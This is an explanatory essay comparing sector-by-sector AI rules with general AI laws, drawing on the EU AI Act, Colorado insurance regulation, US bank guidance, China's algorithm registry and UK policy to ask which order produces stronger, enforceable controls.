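# Sector-by-Sector AI Rules Before a General AI Law: Does the Order Yield Stronger Controls?

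## What sector rules, general laws and strong controls are

Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a single industry, such as banking or insurance, and usually come from the authority that already supervises it. Others cover the whole economy. Governments have introduced the two kinds in different orders. US bank regulators issued guidance on banks' quantitative models in 2011, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The European Union (EU) adopted a single AI Act in 2024 and is now working out how to apply it to employers, lenders and makers of medical devices.

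Regulators and scholars disagree about whether starting with sector rules or a general law gives stronger controls. Some think the order matters less than the powers of the authority that applies the rules. The dispute is harder to settle because people use the term "AI regulation" loosely. The taxonomy *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) found it applied to instruments as different as the British government's 2023 policy, which contains no binding requirement, and the EU's AI Act, which carries financial penalties. It warns that people who confuse the two may believe in protections they do not have.

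### Three kinds of rule

A sector rule is a requirement or supervisory expectation that applies to one industry or one use of AI. For example, the Colorado statute *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (Colorado General Assembly, 2021) forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other listed traits. It also directs the state's insurance commissioner to write detailed rules for each type of insurance. These must require each insurer to disclose its outside data sources, explain how it uses them, run a risk management framework to detect discrimination, and have its chief risk officer attest to the framework. The commissioner's first regulation, for life insurers, took effect on 14 November 2023. *Colorado Adopts Life Insurer AI Governance and Risk Management Regulation* (Baysinger,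 Duchene and colleagues, 2023) called it the first legally binding regulation of its type.

A general law, also called a horizontal law, is a statute that sets AI duties across many sectors. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans certain practices and sets duties for high-risk systems, meaning those used where errors can seriously harm safety or rights, such as in credit, hiring or medicine. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties of a high-risk system's provider, who must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it after sale. These duties apply whichever industry buys the system.

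Colorado has a general law too. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses an automated system in such decisions must notify the people affected and, if the decision goes against them, explain the system's role within 30 days. Two Colorado statutes therefore address insurance, and the legislature dealt with such overlaps by exempting specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

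A technology-specific rule governs one kind of AI, whatever the sector. For example, China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) require a developer to register its model, carry out a security assessment and follow content guidelines before releasing the model to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued these measures, had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, in 2022.

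Real legal systems mix these types. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law, but it adds duties for very large models, defined partly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The three labels therefore describe individual requirements better than they describe whole countries.

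### Legal force, findings and enforcement

Breaking a binding rule, whether a statute or a regulation, is unlawful in itself. Supervisory guidance states what a regulator expects but does not have the force of law. Prabhakar and colleagues record legal force and detail separately because voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it.

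American bank supervision is the standard example. Guidance issued in 2011 covered model risk management, which is how a bank inventories, validates, monitors and limits its quantitative models. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators wrote that the new text sets no "enforceable standards" and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. The legal obligation comes from those older and broader prohibitions.

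Such prohibitions also mean that a sector without an AI rule is seldom without applicable law. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, interviewed seven financial regulators. Officials said that existing financial law generally applies whether or not a firm uses AI. For instance, a lender that turns down an applicant must give that person specific reasons, even if it used a complex model to decide.

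A check on a firm can lead to a supervisory finding or an enforcement action. A supervisory finding is a deficiency that an examiner records and tells the firm to correct, usually in confidence. An enforcement action is a formal legal measure such as an order, a fine, a recall or a ban. GAO counted both. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued 17 supervisory findings about AI, called "matters requiring attention", since fiscal year 2020. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020, including a 2022 case against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The two counts are weak evidence of which agency was stricter, because the agencies have different mandates and a confidential notice does a bank far less harm than a public order.

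Supervisors can correctly identify a problem without getting it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both failed in 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but never issued an enforcement action, which would have required the banks to fix the problems. It attributes this partly to Federal Reserve procedures that were often unclear about when a concern should become a formal action. The Federal Reserve agreed to clarify them but had not yet done so when GAO revisited the subject in November 2024. The case concerned the general running of the two banks, not AI, but examiners who look at AI models work within the same system.

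### Four questions for every control

A control is something an organisation must do or must not do to limit an AI system's risk. Its strength depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the rule state a test? An outsider should be able to hold the evidence against the rule and mark the control as met or not met. A duty to manage AI risk "appropriately" leaves the outsider with an opinion. A duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI can be marked yes or no.
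2. Can an authority obtain the evidence? Colorado's life insurers must produce every part of their governance framework if the state's Division of Insurance requests it. The Division extended the regulation to private car and health insurers from 15 October 2025, and they have had to make evidence of compliance available since 1 July 2026, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) records.
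3. Has it looked? A power to inspect can lie unused. US bank regulators told GAO that they typically review AI as part of broader examinations, and only where their risk-based planning has marked it as relevant.
4. Did anything follow? The consequence may be a correction, an order, a fine, a recall or a ban.

A control is testable if it states a test. It is enforced only when an authority has checked it and a breach has had consequences. A control can have either property without the other. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau punished conduct over the frozen accounts under a broad prohibition that contains no test for AI.

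A record without penalties may mean that firms comply, that nobody has inspected them, or that examiners obtained corrections in private. Although a fine clearly shows that a firm faced a consequence, the absence of fines is weak evidence of anything until one knows whether the authority inspected the firms.

South Korea's duty to notify users of AI is easy to test but, so far, largely unenforced. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires providers of generative AI and "high-impact" AI to tell users in advance that AI is in use. An inspector could check this in a minute by opening the service. But the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains that the Ministry of Science and ICT is allowing a grace period of at least a year. During that period, the ministry generally defers fact-finding investigations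 and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. A company that leaves the notice off an ordinary chatbot in 2026 therefore breaks a binding rule but would normally face no investigation or fine that year. Enforcement could begin in 2027, and some firms will have complied without the threat of a fine, since the ministry runs a help desk for them.

### Why the comparison runs sector by sector

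A government can follow one order in one industry and the opposite order in another, as the EU did in banking and recruitment. Its Capital Requirements Regulation has applied since 1 January 2014, ten years before the AI Act. Under that regulation, a bank may calculate its capital needs with its own internal models only if its supervisor gives permission, and it must validate those models, which means having people independent of the builders check them. In recruitment, employers had to obey data protection and discrimination laws, but before the AI Act no EU rule required them to validate a program that sorts job applications. The AI Act was the first EU law to regulate such programs as a class, though lawmakers have since postponed the duties that apply to them.

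The EU started with sector rules for banks but with the general law for recruitment. A verdict on the EU as a whole would describe neither case, so the unit of comparison is one sector in one jurisdiction, such as banking in the EU or insurance in Colorado.

A second reason is that supervisors differ in strength across sectors. Bank supervisors had examiners, reporting duties and licensing powers long before anyone wrote an AI rule, and most labour regulators have no equivalent. Any difference in the strength of controls between American banks and European employers might therefore come from the order of the rules or from the strength of the supervisor. Comparing the same sector in two places reduces this problem but does not remove it.

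Even a single sector can be too broad a unit. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness but not the models a bank uses to calculate its capital. The older banking rules and the newer general law therefore cover partly different models inside the same bank, and one can be said to have come first only for uses that both cover.

Determining the order also requires deciding what counts as a first step. Many governments published broad ethical principles before they legislated. The EU issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, and China issued its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI in 2021. If such documents counted, nearly every jurisdiction would appear to have started the same way. Bank guidance is also non-binding, but it applies to a defined industry and comes from an authority that examines its firms.

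Sector regulators can also keep making rules after a general law arrives. South Korea's financial regulator introduced an AI guideline for the industry in July 2021, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Promote the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2022). It revised the guidelines five months after the AI Basic Act took effect, and MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026) describes the new version as still voluntary.

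A general law can be proposed or even signed and never take effect. Canada's AI and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Colorado's governor signed the state's first general AI law in May 2024. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and the legislature replaced the whole text before then. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 law as never implemented. Whether sector rules came before a general law can therefore depend on whether the law is dated by its signing or by when it took effect.

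| Jurisdiction | Sector or technology-specific measures | General law |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Capital Requirements Regulation (banks' internal models), applied from 1 January 2014 | AI Act, in force 1 August 2024 |
| United States (federal) | Bank model risk guidance, 4 April 2011; replaced 17 April 2026 | None |
| Colorado | Insurance statute, signed 6 July 2021; life insurance regulation, in effect 14 November 2023; extension to car and health insurance, 15 October 2025 | First law signed May 2024, never in effect; replacement signed 14 May 2026, duties from 1 January 2027 |
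| United Kingdom | Model risk principles for banks, published May 2023, in effect May 2024 | None |
| Canada | Model risk guideline for banks, September 2017 | AI and Data Act, introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021; deep synthesis, 2022; generative AI, 2023 | None |
| South Korea | AI guideline for finance, July 2021; revised version in effect 22 June 2026 | AI Basic Act, in effect 22 January 2026 |

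## The case for sector rules first

Supporters of sector rules give four reasons for writing them before a general law. A rule for one use of AI can fit the risks of that use. Sector regulators already have inspectors, legal access to firms and knowledge of their industries. Regulators learn from each rule how to write the next. And narrow rules pass sooner than general ones. The British government has relied mostly on the arguments about fit and existing expertise. The fullest account of how regulators learn from successive rules comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

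### Rules that fit the use

The UK government declined to label whole sectors or technologies as high-risk in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It pointed out that some AI in critical infrastructure is used only to detect superficial scratches on machinery. A chatbot for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. A regulator that knows the setting can also weigh the harm a system might do against the benefits lost by not using it.

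Tailored rules also avoid a drafting problem, because a general statute has to define AI and a fixed definition can quickly become outdated. The ministers named two features that call for special treatment: adaptivity, meaning that a system infers patterns people often cannot see, and autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without a human's express intent. They left each regulator to define AI for its own field. Even the European Commission, whose proposal became the AI Act, conceded that tailored rules work better where they apply.

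China's treatment of delivery riders shows how specific a narrow rule can be. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of the food-delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights. China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms then required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan (2024), for *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. But the duty is vague enough that an inspector would struggle to judge whether a company had met it. Sheehan had only anecdotal evidence about riders' conditions afterwards, which suggested the work was still gruelling.

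### Supervisors already in place

Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for the white paper, wrote that regulators "understand the risks in their sectors and are best placed" to regulate AI proportionately. The British medicines regulator had already published a roadmap in 2022 clarifying the requirements for AI in medical devices.

Regulators can use existing powers against AI products before anyone writes an AI rule. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered a three-week block on app store downloads of Toutiao, a popular news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another app from the same company, ByteDance. China had no rule on recommendation algorithms then, and both agencies acted as regulators of online content. The punishments were quick and severe, but other companies could learn little from them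 about which algorithms would be acceptable.

Regulators can also know an industry well without understanding AI. When ByteDance staff later met CAC officials about their algorithms, they had to "rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites. The CAC makes up for this by consulting outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred experts for one regulation. British ministers admitted in the white paper that some of their own regulators had limited capacity and access to AI expertise, which might make enforcement inconsistent.

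### China's three rules and their shared registry

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that the CAC built up its ability to regulate AI by issuing one targeted rule after another. These rules cover specific technologies rather than sectors, but they are still relevant to the case for sector rules because they are narrow, they came before any general law, and a regulator with an existing remit wrote them.

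| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Effect on the algorithm registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Created it |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Added a separate process for firms that supply the technology to other services |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Kept the filing duty; officials began to withhold acceptance |

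In late 2019 the CAC had already issued two broad regulations on online content that touched on deepfakes and recommendation systems, but their wording was vague. The 2021 rule was much more concrete. It gave users the right to turn off recommendations and to get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests, and it barred unreasonable price discrimination. It also required platforms to manually adjust lists of popular topics to match the government's priorities.

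The deep synthesis rule carried some of the 2019 ideas further. It requires providers to put a digital watermark in generated content and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. Officials signed it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule technically covered generated text, but the CAC judged it insufficient. Its drafters had been thinking of deepfakes, and the labels that make sense for those do much less about the problems of a chatbot. The rule also left out services that run offline. Less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI, to apply alongside the deep synthesis rule.

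China's speed supports the claim that narrow rules pass sooner. The CAC took about four months to go from draft to final text on recommendation algorithms, ten on deep synthesis and three on generative AI. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Sheehan found that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European law but had to go ahead without it because it moved so slowly. However, the CAC issues its rules jointly with other ministries and needs no legislative vote, so some of the difference comes from who makes the rules rather than how narrow they are. Colorado allows a fairer comparison because one legislature passed both kinds of law. Its 2021 insurance statute produced a binding regulation for life insurers in just over two years, while the general AI law signed in 2024 never took effect.

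All three Chinese rules use the same registry. A company must file an algorithm within ten working days of launch if it has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", phrases that cover most large online platforms. The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. Most were a page long, with six short answers. The microblogging company Weibo wrote that it ranks popular searches by the sum of three popularity scores multiplied by an interaction rate. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) remarks that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

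The CAC collects much more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name each open-source and self-built dataset behind an algorithm, give its source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Companies must also upload an assessment of the algorithm's security, but they do not appear to hand over code. The regulator obtains evidence, but the company writes it, and the regulator's officials may not understand it well.

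Sheehan's main argument is that the registry is useful even if the early filings are not. Ministries can attach its standard form to any later rule and change the questions as they learn what to ask. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because it makes each new measure easier to write. Sheehan and Du add that officials had not known what information they lacked, and that they can see from even a thin filing where to demand more.

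The generative AI rule that followed fits the argument quite well. It mostly told providers to meet their existing filing duties, so its drafters did not have to invent a new procedure. Officials then began to withhold acceptance of a filing until the model satisfied them, which made registration resemble licensing. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body drafted numerical tests for models to pass before registration. Less than 4 percent of the material in each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's outputs on sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. In about two years the CAC had gone from asking for short descriptions to setting something close to a pass mark.

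Scholars disagree about how far the change went. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives both Sheehan's view and that of Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, who reports lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. If Zhang is right, the registry has become less strict than Sheehan's account suggests. The final rules on generative AI were also significantly less restrictive than the April 2023 draft, which required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no developer could guarantee. Much of the CAC's testing is for political acceptability, so a stricter registry does not necessarily mean better control of other risks.

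Sheehan expected the sequence to end in a general law. Chinese ministries had regulated the internet through narrow measures during the 2000s and early 2010s, and the state then drew on these for its 2017 Cybersecurity Law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would start preparing a draft AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. That forecast is now more than three years old, and a later section compares it with what happened.

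### Britain's version of the policy

The white paper planned a sequence too, but a much gentler one. Ministers gave every regulator the same five non-binding principles to apply within its remit: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. A central government team would monitor the results and look for gaps. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed it was unnecessary. Donelan argued that "rushing to legislate too early" would risk undue burdens on business.

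The UK government said in its reply to the consultation on the paper that this approach let regulators create "bespoke measures" for different parts of the economy. But any binding force had to come from each regulator's existing law. The principles could guide the use of strong law, such as that on medical devices, but they added little that an inspector could enforce where the law was weak.

A Labour government has since replaced the Conservative one, but the official position has changed less than one might expect. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering a parliamentary question for the Foreign Office on 28 September 2026, wrote that the UK is committed to a "context-based" approach in which existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Ministers have become less sure that this is enough for the most capable models. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*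 (2026) reports that a government spokesperson conceded the existing framework might not always suffice. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Narayan announced in a later statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government would consider how a cyber security bill could better protect essential services.

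On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further on AI. The government has no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A few days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, again described Britain's oversight as sector-based and rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

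### What climate policy suggests about order

The best-developed theory of why early, narrow measures might lead to stricter ones comes from climate policy. A carbon price is hard to pass because it puts visible costs on well-organised industries and spreads its benefits thinly. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) argued that governments do better to begin by supporting clean energy, for example with guaranteed prices for solar power. This support creates firms and investors who have a stake in stricter climate policy and lobby for it. *Policy Sequencing Toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) added that early support also makes clean technology cheaper, which reduces the burden of a later carbon price. Its examples were California and the EU.

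*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method for tightening climate policy in stages. A government identifies the barriers to a stricter policy, starts with measures that lower them, and then tightens the policy. The barriers the paper describes include cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and the worry that other countries will free-ride, enjoying the benefits without sharing the effort.

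The institutional part carries over to AI best. The CAC gained a filing system, contacts in the companies and some technical understanding, and used all three in its later rules.

The argument about cost holds only in part. A company that has already listed its training data can reuse the list for the next rule, although some Chinese companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. But early rules lower compliance costs mainly for the firms they cover. A drop in the price of solar panels helps every buyer, whereas a bank's validation team doesn't help an employer that buys hiring software. Climate sequencing mostly tightens policy on a single problem, while moving from sector rules to a general AI law also extends duties to industries that have had no practice with them.

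A coalition for expanding AI rules is even harder to find. The early climate measures paid people, while AI rules mostly impose obligations on them. Some businesses might gain from stricter rules, such as those selling audits and testing, an industry in which the British government hoped to lead. Firms that already comply might want their competitors bound too. But neither group has as simple an interest in expanding the rules as a solar manufacturer has in expanding its subsidy.

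Free-riding is a serious barrier for AI, and sector rules do little to lower it. Reynolds warned that extra rules could make it harder for Britain to get advanced American systems, and Burnham's preference for international agreement reflects a similar worry. Better model validation in British banks would not ease either worry.

Sequencing also takes time. Governments supported solar and wind power for many years before they could rely on the results, and AI regulators may not have that long. In a letter that Burnham read to the Liaison Committee, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development (reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit planned for November 2027.

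### Learning that stays in one agency

The main objection to starting with sector rules is that what one regulator learns may never reach the others. China is an unusually favourable case, because the CAC led the drafting of all three rules and runs the registry they share. Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved on to vehicles, finance or frontier research, where other ministries have the expertise and compete for influence. Those ministries do co-sign the CAC's rules and sometimes add to them; the ban on using recommendation algorithms for unfair competition probably came from the market regulator. But co-signing a rule does not necessarily teach an agency how to examine an algorithm.

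In Britain, many regulators had to learn at once. The white paper warned that some risks fall between regulators' remits, and that a regulator might stretch its own remit to fill a gap. It proposed the central team as the remedy. More than three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, Computer Weekly (2026) reported from one of the committee's hearings, where witnesses called for more money and closer co-operation.

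The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. It has strong evidence that co-ordination is lacking, but weaker evidence on whether a general law should come before sector rules. It set out to learn whether existing law protects human rights, and did not compare industries that had AI rules early with industries that had none. A new regulator would also need to recruit people who know AI, and would start without existing regulators' knowledge of their industries.

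Early rules may also create groups that defend them against a general law. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner warned that in climate policy, firms that profit from an early subsidy can capture excess gains and keep a second-best policy in place. In 2023 Sheehan thought Chinese AI policy was still fairly open, because ministries and state-owned companies had not spent decades fighting over it. But companies were already trying to influence the rules. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake" and urged regulators to be tolerant. The CAC adopted the term but gave it a much wider definition that covered generated text as well as faked video. Tencent may have ended up with a milder rule that reached more of its products.

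Sector regulation can hold back a general law even without industry lobbying. In its response to the human rights committee on 20 November 2026, the government stressed the continuing role of Britain's existing specialist regulators. The more regulators a country already has working on AI, the more easily ministers can answer calls for a general law by pointing to them, even for uses that no regulator covers well.

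## The case for a general law first

Supporters of a general law argue that it can reach uses of AI that no regulator covers well. Sector rules protect people only where a regulator has written them, but a general law can set minimum duties for employers, schools and shops that have no strong regulator of their own. Some also expect a general law to create authorities that later press for stricter rules.

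EU officials compared the two approaches before they proposed the AI Act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) considers five options, from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to a law covering every AI system.

### What the Commission compared

The sectoral option (option 2) would have extended what the EU already did for drones and for trading algorithms on financial markets. Whenever a use of AI caused concern, lawmakers would pass a new law for it or revise an old one. For toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products, they would add AI requirements to existing safety law, and the usual bodies would check compliance. Uses such as recruitment or school admissions would each need a separate initiative, like the hiring-tools law then before New York City's council, which the Commission cited. Each law could define AI differently and have its own enforcers. Authorities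 from different sectors would have no common forum and no power to investigate jointly.

The main alternative (option 3) was one law for high-risk systems in every sector. A system would count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check before sale. Officials drew up a list of other high-risk uses based on ten criteria, including how severe the harm could be, whether people could opt out, whether the result could be reversed, and how far existing EU law already dealt with the risk. The Commission left algorithmic trading off the list because a detailed regulation already governed it, so even the general law was designed partly around existing sector rules.

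Before selling a listed system, a provider would have to show that the system meets the law's requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. A variant, option 3+, added voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk group. A company that falsely claimed to follow a code would commit an unfair commercial practice. Option 4, the broadest, applied the high-risk duties to all AI.

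All these options except the voluntary label contained the same bans on general social scoring by public authorities and on systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them psychological or physical harm. They also set the same limits on identifying people remotely in public places by their faces or other biometric traits. The choice between sector laws and a general law therefore did not affect the rules for the uses that officials considered worst.

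### How the options fared

The Commission rated each option against a baseline of no new EU law.

| Objective | Sector laws (2) | General law for high-risk AI (3) | The same plus voluntary codes (3+) | General law for all AI (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | Partially better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty for developers and investors | Partially better | Better | Better | Better |
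| Enforcement | Partially better | Better | Better | Much better |
| A single EU market for trustworthy AI | Partially better | Better | Much better | Better |

The law for all AI had the best ratings on safety and enforcement, but officials rejected it as disproportionate because it would have imposed the same cost per system on far more systems, many of which posed little risk. They chose the general law for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes.

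Only the safety and enforcement criteria directly concern how strong the controls would be. Legal certainty and the single market mostly concern investment and trade, and a uniform law scores well on them whether it is strict or lax. Leaving them out does not change the ranking, because the sectoral option also scored lower on safety and enforcement.

The Commission conceded that sector laws "will probably limit risks" better than a general law in the cases they cover, because they can fit each use precisely. It also expected them to deal well with AI in health care, which already had a well-developed regulatory system.

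### Why it still chose a general law

The Commission favoured a general law mainly because it expected sector laws to leave too much out. Lawmakers would act only after concerns had emerged, leaving people without AI-specific protection in the meantime, and they would address product safety more often than fundamental rights. A policy made up mainly of amendments to product law could also miss stand-alone software, such as a program that manages an electricity or water supply.

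When comparing the options, the Commission also argued that sector laws could not spread duties along the value chain, meaning the line of companies from the developer of an AI system to the organisation that uses it. This contradicts its description of the sectoral option, where it wrote that such laws would cover the full value chain and could put duties on users. The claim that they could not spread duties seems more plausible for software that several industries buy. A banking law binds banks and a medical law binds device makers, but neither necessarily reaches the developer that supplies both.

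Differing definitions of AI were another problem, especially for systems covered by several laws. The Commission wanted the general law first partly so that it could supply a single definition. New liability rules and revised product safety laws would then build on it. The general requirements would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but lawmakers would take them into account when they next amended those sectors' rules.

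Finally, the Commission warned that case-by-case drafting would take an uncertain and possibly very long time because so many laws were involved. This argument looks weaker now, because the AI Act itself took more than three years to enter into force and lawmakers have since postponed its high-risk duties. A series of sector laws might have taken even longer, but some of them could have taken effect earlier.

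All the ratings were predictions. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records that the draft focused on the legal form of the options without sufficiently explaining their content, and that it lacked a complete set of options. The board approved a revised draft in March 2021 but still found the cost figures poorly justified. Officials had estimated the initial cost of compliance for one system at €6,000 to €7,000, but they listed the reduction in risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable".

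The ratings also depended on the Commission's assumption that national authorities would have enough money and technical skill to enforce the general law. The Commission expected authorities under the sector laws to receive new powers and resources too, but rated that option lower because enforcement could vary between sectors.

### Uses that no British regulator clearly covers

Britain's government relied on existing regulators to apply its AI principles. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, identified areas where nobody clearly had this job. The institute found that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, even within regulated industries. Regulators covered education and policing unevenly. There was often no direct regulator for central government departments using AI to administer benefits or detect tax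 fraud, or for much of retail. According to the institute, the areas where Britain had historically built strong oversight, such as finance and medicines, overlapped little with those where AI posed significant risks.

The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to work out how the gaps would affect individuals in three imagined cases: an employer using AI to manage shifts, a lender analysing biometric data in a mortgage application, and a Department for Work and Pensions chatbot advising people applying for benefits.

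| Question | Shifts at work | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements that the decision-maker must consider in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
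| Could the person use that right in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant came out best because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers over lenders and an ombudsman settles complaints free of charge. But even this applicant would struggle to discover that the system had caused the harm. AWO assumed that ministers would carry out their white paper and that Parliament would pass a data protection bill in its 2023 form, so its ratings are legal forecasts, not a record of real cases.

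The analysis is good evidence of gaps, but weaker evidence that a general law would fill them. The employee in the first case was already covered by two general laws, the UK's data protection regulation and the Equality Act, but AWO still thought enforcement unlikely. The regulators responsible for those laws, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, "do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information" to protect people reliably. The mortgage applicant did better because they had the protection of a sector regulator as well as the general laws.

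The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have a legal duty to have regard to the AI principles and report their progress to Parliament. It also asked for much more funding for regulators and a common set of powers, since education regulators, for instance, could not compel organisations to publish data. It proposed an AI ombudsman and suggested a "backstop regulator" for areas that had none.

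Later findings suggest that the gaps remain. In its 2025–26 inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It also concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, a concern similar to the Commission's about the value chain. Another parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in the safeguards for the most capable models, including the lack of a legal power to access them. The Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator with that power, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research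 group* (2026).

Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, telling Parliament in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK" by regulators who can tailor their approach. Parker's *Great public expectations* reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". Lloyd's answer works for a bank or a drug company, but it does little for a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets, because no employment regulator is responsible for tailoring its approach to that case.

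### Privacy laws and the authorities they created

The history of privacy law suggests that a general law can lead to stronger rules by creating an authority that wants them. *Protectors of Privacy* (Newman, 2008) compares Europe's "comprehensive" privacy regimes with the "limited" approach in the United States. Countries such as France and West Germany passed laws in the 1970s that covered both government and business and set up specialised data protection authorities. The United States wrote separate rules for particular kinds of records and created no equivalent authority.

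Parsons's review of *Protectors of Privacy* summarizes Newman's argument that Europe's lead in data protection came largely from national authorities with binding coercive powers, and not from market size alone. Officials in these authorities also worked together across borders, and Newman treats them as drivers of the EU's 1995 privacy directive. The authorities' influence came partly from their power to stop companies from sending personal data abroad, which gave foreign governments a reason to adopt similar laws. In 1989, for example, the French authority made Fiat guarantee French standards by contract before it could send staff records from France to Italy, which then had no data protection law.

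Sheehan described a similar process in China, but China began with narrow rules on particular technologies, while Europe's privacy authorities began with laws that covered nearly every industry. That breadth helped, because an authority responsible for all personal data does not have to wait for a new law each time another industry begins to collect it.

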